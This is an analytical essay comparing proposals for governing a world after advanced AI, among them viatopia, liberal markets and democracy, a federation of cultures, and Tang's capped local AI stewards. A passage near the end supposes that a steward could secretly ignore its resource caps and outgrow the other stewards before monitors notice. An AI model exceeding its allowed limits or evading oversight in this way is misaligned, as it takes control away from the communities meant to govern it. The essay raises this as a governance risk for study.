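In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate society he calls "viatopia", meaning roughly "by way of this place". It would put people in a good position to find out what the best society looks like, so its designers would not have to know in advance, as the designers of a utopia would. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who does not yet know what she wants to do with her life. A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people decide to aim for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid wars. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time.

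MacAskill contrasts this with Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which deals with the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks superintelligence will raise too many problems at once for that to work. People will have to decide, for example, whether to develop AI quickly to cure diseases or slowly to stay safe, and they cannot do so without some idea of what future they want.

A viatopia could have an overseer or do without one. MacAskill's provisional list of its features includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which could conflict with the communities' power to dismiss an overseer. The two are compatible if communities can easily dismiss the overseer but can't easily abolish the right to do so, much as voters in a democracy can easily replace a government but not abolish elections.

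MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible viatopia.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, object that both ideas sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. On MacAskill's formal definition, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine two strategies. In one, a small, well-meaning group seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of reaching a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. In the other, people keep markets and democracy and are certain to reach a society worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but it is the only strategy that could produce a viatopia.

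This is a fair warning against treating a threshold as a target. MacAskill could reply that the threshold only defines the word, and that people should still choose democracy because it has the higher expected value. His definition also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, and he notes that, on some moral views, nothing a dictator achieved after seizing power could be near the best. But this rules out a coup only for people who hold such a view, and someone who cares only about results could still be tempted by a coup with better odds.

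Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection on the basis of economic growth. An economy that grows 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so people who wanted to spend 200 years preparing for radical change would first have to prevent it. Goldstein and Salib ask whether this would mean banning AI development and space settlement. They think liberal societies are already carrying out the long reflection if it means only that people continue to debate their values.

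A defender could answer that only irreversible steps have to wait. The city could keep growing and the farmers could buy tractors, so long as nobody locked in their values or set off for other stars. That would be a much smaller restriction on freedom, but one ship could be enough to break it. Somebody would therefore need the power to stop every launch, so the reflection would probably need an overseer.

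MacAskill suggests that reflection with a superintelligence's help might not take very long in calendar time. But Stefan Torges, also writing for Forethought, holds that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". The people of the religious town could read in an hour what they would believe after a century of debate without coming to believe it.

If an AI reflected on everyone's behalf and reached conclusions that people rejected, Goldstein and Salib would let it argue its case in public but give it no power to impose its view. They doubt this would have much effect, since the AI might persuade nobody. But Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion suggest that the AI could greatly influence the outcome even without official power, at least in the short run.

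### Markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib would rely on markets and democracy even in the distant future, although they expect both to need large changes. In one example, civilisation spreads across many planets, some of which mostly govern themselves. The planets belong to many levels of federation, with wider levels requiring less of their members. This resembles the two-layer arrangement, but with democratic governments in place of the overseer.

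They favor markets partly because a planner could not always learn what things are worth to people just by collecting more data. A farmer, for example, may not know what a field is worth to her until somebody offers her a price for it. They add that when markets work properly, even a perfect AI planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Governments can tax pollution, break up monopolies and move money from rich to poor.

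Their most useful argument for democracy is that it lets people correct mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This partly answers Rost's worry that people could not judge a ruler far cleverer than they are, since a farmer who cannot follow the reasoning behind a flood defence can still see that her house has flooded. The argument is weaker for disasters that come without warning, or for rulers that can hide their failures.

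Goldstein and Salib are less worried than many writers about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change. One well-known argument that lock-in could happen assumes a dominant institution that no one can challenge militarily or economically. They reply that no such institution has ever existed, and they do not see why people in a free society would agree to create one. But in *AGI and World Government*, one project pulls ahead without needing anyone else's agreement, and by the time others understand what has happened, they may be too weak to object.

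The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Goldstein and Salib mention Standard Oil as a monopoly that a democracy broke up. The United States did so in 1911, about forty years after Rockefeller founded the company. If an AI project took forty years to become dominant, courts and voters would have many chances to restrain it. If it took six months, there might not be an election in that time.

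Markets may also give a slow-growing community little protection. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever owned them first. They regard this as a safeguard against permanent oligarchy, and it may well be one, but the city could still buy up the farmers' valley, as the AIs could in Tegmark's libertarian utopia. If the farmers sell 1 percent of their remaining land each year, they will have lost nearly two thirds of the valley after a century, although every sale was voluntary. They could prevent this by owning the land in common and forbidding sales. Goldstein and Salib warn that common ownership tends to reduce growth, but the farmers might accept that.

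Democracies would also have to stop people from copying AIs to gain votes. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying a vote to AIs that merely serve an owner, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, limiting how fast they reproduce, or requiring random variation in the politics of new AIs. They think many such rules would have to be in a constitution, so that ordinary majorities couldn't change them. These would in effect be base rules, and enforcing a limit on copying would probably require inspecting every large data centre. A liberal federation might therefore need a powerful enforcer too, though voters could replace the people in charge of it.

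### Ramsahoye's grid

The valley's farmers could also keep all their land and still lose their way of life, if their children came to prefer the city's. Ramsahoye classifies possible futures by how well communities preserve their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures persist** | Enclosure: each community keeps its culture, but nobody can leave | Uplift: different cultures persist, and people can move between them |
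| **Cultures fade** | Collapse: communities lose their cultures, and nothing from outside can revive them | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

Ramsahoye hopes for uplift, a more cautious form of Nozick's framework. A takeover could happen if one state won a race to build powerful AI and imposed its values. It could also happen unintentionally, if AI helped people produce ideas that spread like a virus. Or everyone might sincerely come to share one attractive vision of the good life. Ramsahoye counts even this as a loss, because whatever was valuable in the alternatives would be lost.

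Enclosure could begin as a defence against takeover. A community might have AI screen every message from outside, then close its border because visitors also bring ideas. In an extreme case, it might design its members never to want to leave. An overseer that judged freedom by counting complaints would then find nothing wrong. Collapse combines closed borders with a failure to pass on any culture, and Ramsahoye compares it to a global dark age that may never end.

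Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the article, identifies its central difficulty as the "symmetry problem". The barriers that protect a culture from outside influence also trap its members and stop them from learning that they might be wrong. If the religious town blocks the city's propaganda, it may also block a letter telling a young woman where she could live, and opening the border lets in both. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, and regards this as an open question.

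Filters could be made selective by judging messages by their methods rather than their effects. Blocking only deception would stop a recruiter's lie but let through an honest offer of refuge, while blocking everything likely to make people leave would stop both. But honest descriptions of city life might still empty the town, and its elders would then want the broader filter. A ban on lies might therefore protect the members' freedom to choose without doing much to protect the culture.

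The grid also treats every loss of cultural continuity as a failure. If the townspeople debate computers for ten years and vote to allow them, they have changed their own culture. An outsider measuring continuity might find it hard to distinguish this from slow manipulation by a neighbour, because the two differ in how the change happened, which the grid does not record.

Ramsahoye prefers a democratic world federation that would guarantee free movement, let people found new communities and contain cultures that try to dominate others. AIs could represent the cultures in a kind of parliament. Ramsahoye thinks the transition should rely on voluntary cooperation, but the federation might use targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that stopped its members from leaving.

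Containment would work only if defences against manipulation were better than the means of manipulation. Otherwise, Ramsahoye says, the federation would have to exclude expansionist cultures or perhaps eliminate them. Allowing this would be very dangerous, because a federation could call almost any confident minority expansionist. Many religious communities want to convert everyone, including some that have lived peacefully beside others for centuries. It would be safer to punish particular acts, such as secretly manipulating another community's children, whatever the culprit's culture.

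Ramsahoye also thinks it would be a lesser moral catastrophe if a variety of cultures persisted forever without any process for selecting the best. Someone who believes there is one correct morality should probably agree, but a value pluralist need not.

### Tang's local stewards

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang proposes many limited AIs instead of a single powerful one. Tang models them on the *kami* of Japanese Shinto, spirits that may each belong to a particular river, forest or tree. A river's guardian does not seek to manage the forest. Similarly, each AI steward would look after one community, place or activity and answer to the people involved in it. Since most people belong to several communities, no steward would control anyone's whole life. A podcast from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (2025) describes a book that Tang was writing with a colleague at the institute about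 how to build such a system.

Tang would have builders cap each steward's resources, give it an expiry date and bind it to agreements not to expand, rather than trust it to be modest by nature. A steward could take on a new task only with fresh democratic approval. The Institute for Ethics in AI adds that stewards should put the health of a community's relationships ahead of their own survival. A steward like this would be much easier to dismiss than an overseer, because its community would never have depended on it for everything.

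Tang's experience in Taiwan gives some evidence that AI can help people make their own rules. In response to scam advertisements that used faked videos of famous people, the government texted 200,000 people to ask for ideas. It then invited a roughly representative group of 447 citizens to discuss the ideas online in 44 small groups. AI assistants transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals. More than 85 percent supported the final package, and the legislature passed amendments within months.

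This is a good model for community rules, but Taiwan already had a legislature to pass the law and a state to enforce it against companies that disagreed. The communities Tang's stewards would serve might have no such state above them.

### Disputes between stewards

Tang recognizes that stewards might fight each other but rejects a bigger AI to rule over them. Instead, the stewards would agree on shared rules, as countries agree on trade laws, and solve each problem at the most local level that can handle it. In Tang's example, a "national-level AI" should leave a city's AI alone unless the city cannot solve a problem by itself.

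A city upstream of some farms might start taking a third more water from the river. The city's steward might say the shared rules allow this in a dry year, while the farmers' steward says they do not. If the two stewards cannot agree, a higher-level AI could decide. It would also have to decide whether the dispute was serious enough to justify stepping in, so the limits of its power would depend largely on its own judgement.

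The city might ignore that AI's ruling if the AI could only publish it, but an AI that could force any community to comply would be an overseer, even if it intervened once in a hundred years. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes a similar difficulty with exit rights, because nobody can leave the authority that enforces those rights.

The stewards could avoid creating an overseer by separating judgement from force. A court with no means of enforcement would decide disputes, and the other stewards would act together against any steward that defied it. This might work well among many communities of similar size, but it would not work in the three-communities example, because the farms and the town together have only a fifth of the people. They would need allies from outside the region, or an agreement that kept some of the city's power under joint control.

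Critics also doubt that limited AIs could survive beside unlimited ones, since any steward that secretly ignored its caps would gain an advantage. If one of ten equally strong stewards started doubling its strength every month, it would match the other nine combined after a little over three months. With a hundred stewards, matching the other 99 would take about six and a half months, only about three and a half months longer. If the rogue in the group of ten instead grew by 3 percent a year, the other nine would have 74 years to notice and respond.

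Tang's answer is to build shared infrastructure that makes decentralised defence easier, including registers that identify AI agents. This could help considerably if it let the others detect a cheat within days. A steward also needs computing power and electricity to grow, and the communities could monitor both. But if AI can improve very quickly using hardware it already has, inspectors may see nothing unusual until it is too late. Tang's proposal and Forethought's prediction of a world government therefore both depend on how fast one AI could pull ahead of all the others, which is uncertain.

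### Peace, base rules and cruelty

The proposals divide power in very different ways, and some of them leave important decisions open.

| Proposal | Who enforces peace | Who can change the base rules | What happens to a cruel community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition project | The project's superintelligence | Member governments, with fixed voting shares | The coalition decides, but its assurances would protect outsiders |
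| Viatopia | Left open | Left open, though change should not be easy | Left open |
| Markets and democracy | Elected governments at several levels | Voters, with some rules harder to change | Courts could protect its members, but the widest federation would require little |
| World federation | The federation, helped by defensive technology | Representatives of the cultures, possibly AIs | The federation may intervene if members cannot leave |
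| Local stewards | Stewards acting together, or a higher-level AI | Communities, by agreement | Other stewards have no mandate unless the shared rules give them one |

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people's preferences among such futures depend heavily on what they fear most. People who mainly fear that a small group will misuse a dangerous technology will accept more concentrated power, while those who mainly fear lock-in will want power spread out, even if that means some disorder. Better evidence about AI could change people's minds about which danger is greater, but they might still disagree about how much risk of one to accept to avoid the other.

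It also finds that positive visions usually skip the period when AI is becoming powerful but the institutions to manage it don't yet exist. The organizer of the workshop on post-AGI outcomes wrote afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would be respected. *AGI and World Government* is a partial exception because it starts with the project that builds the AI. Life under Ramsahoye's federation or Tang's stewards might be better, but one fast-moving project could prevent either arrangement from starting.

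The proposals differ most from Yudkowsky's Sysop in how they handle cruelty. The Sysop would make it impossible to harm anyone without consent. Consider how the proposals would treat a hypothetical fourth community that whips children for minor offences and teaches them that this is just. Its border is open, but hardly anybody leaves. Ramsahoye's test for intervention depends mainly on whether people are free to leave, so it might not apply. A steward that answered to the adults might even help them run the system. In a liberal federation, a child could in principle go to court, but someone would have to tell her that the court existed.

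A base rule against serious physical harm to children would cover this case without depending on who leaves. The community could still rightly say that outsiders were imposing their values. That complaint would be fairer if the rule grew to cover the religious town's lessons or the farmers' early bedtimes. To keep the rule narrow, the communities could list the forbidden injuries and add to the list only if most communities approve. They could also send doctors from several communities to examine children, so that no single AI both discovered the harm and decided how to respond.

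A large or well-armed community might refuse to admit the doctors. The others could stop trading with it and offer refuge to anyone who reached them, but this might take years to work, and the children would still be hurt in the meantime. An overseer could end the whipping in an afternoon. The communities would have to weigh those years of harm against the danger of keeping an overseer that could force changes on any of them just as quickly.
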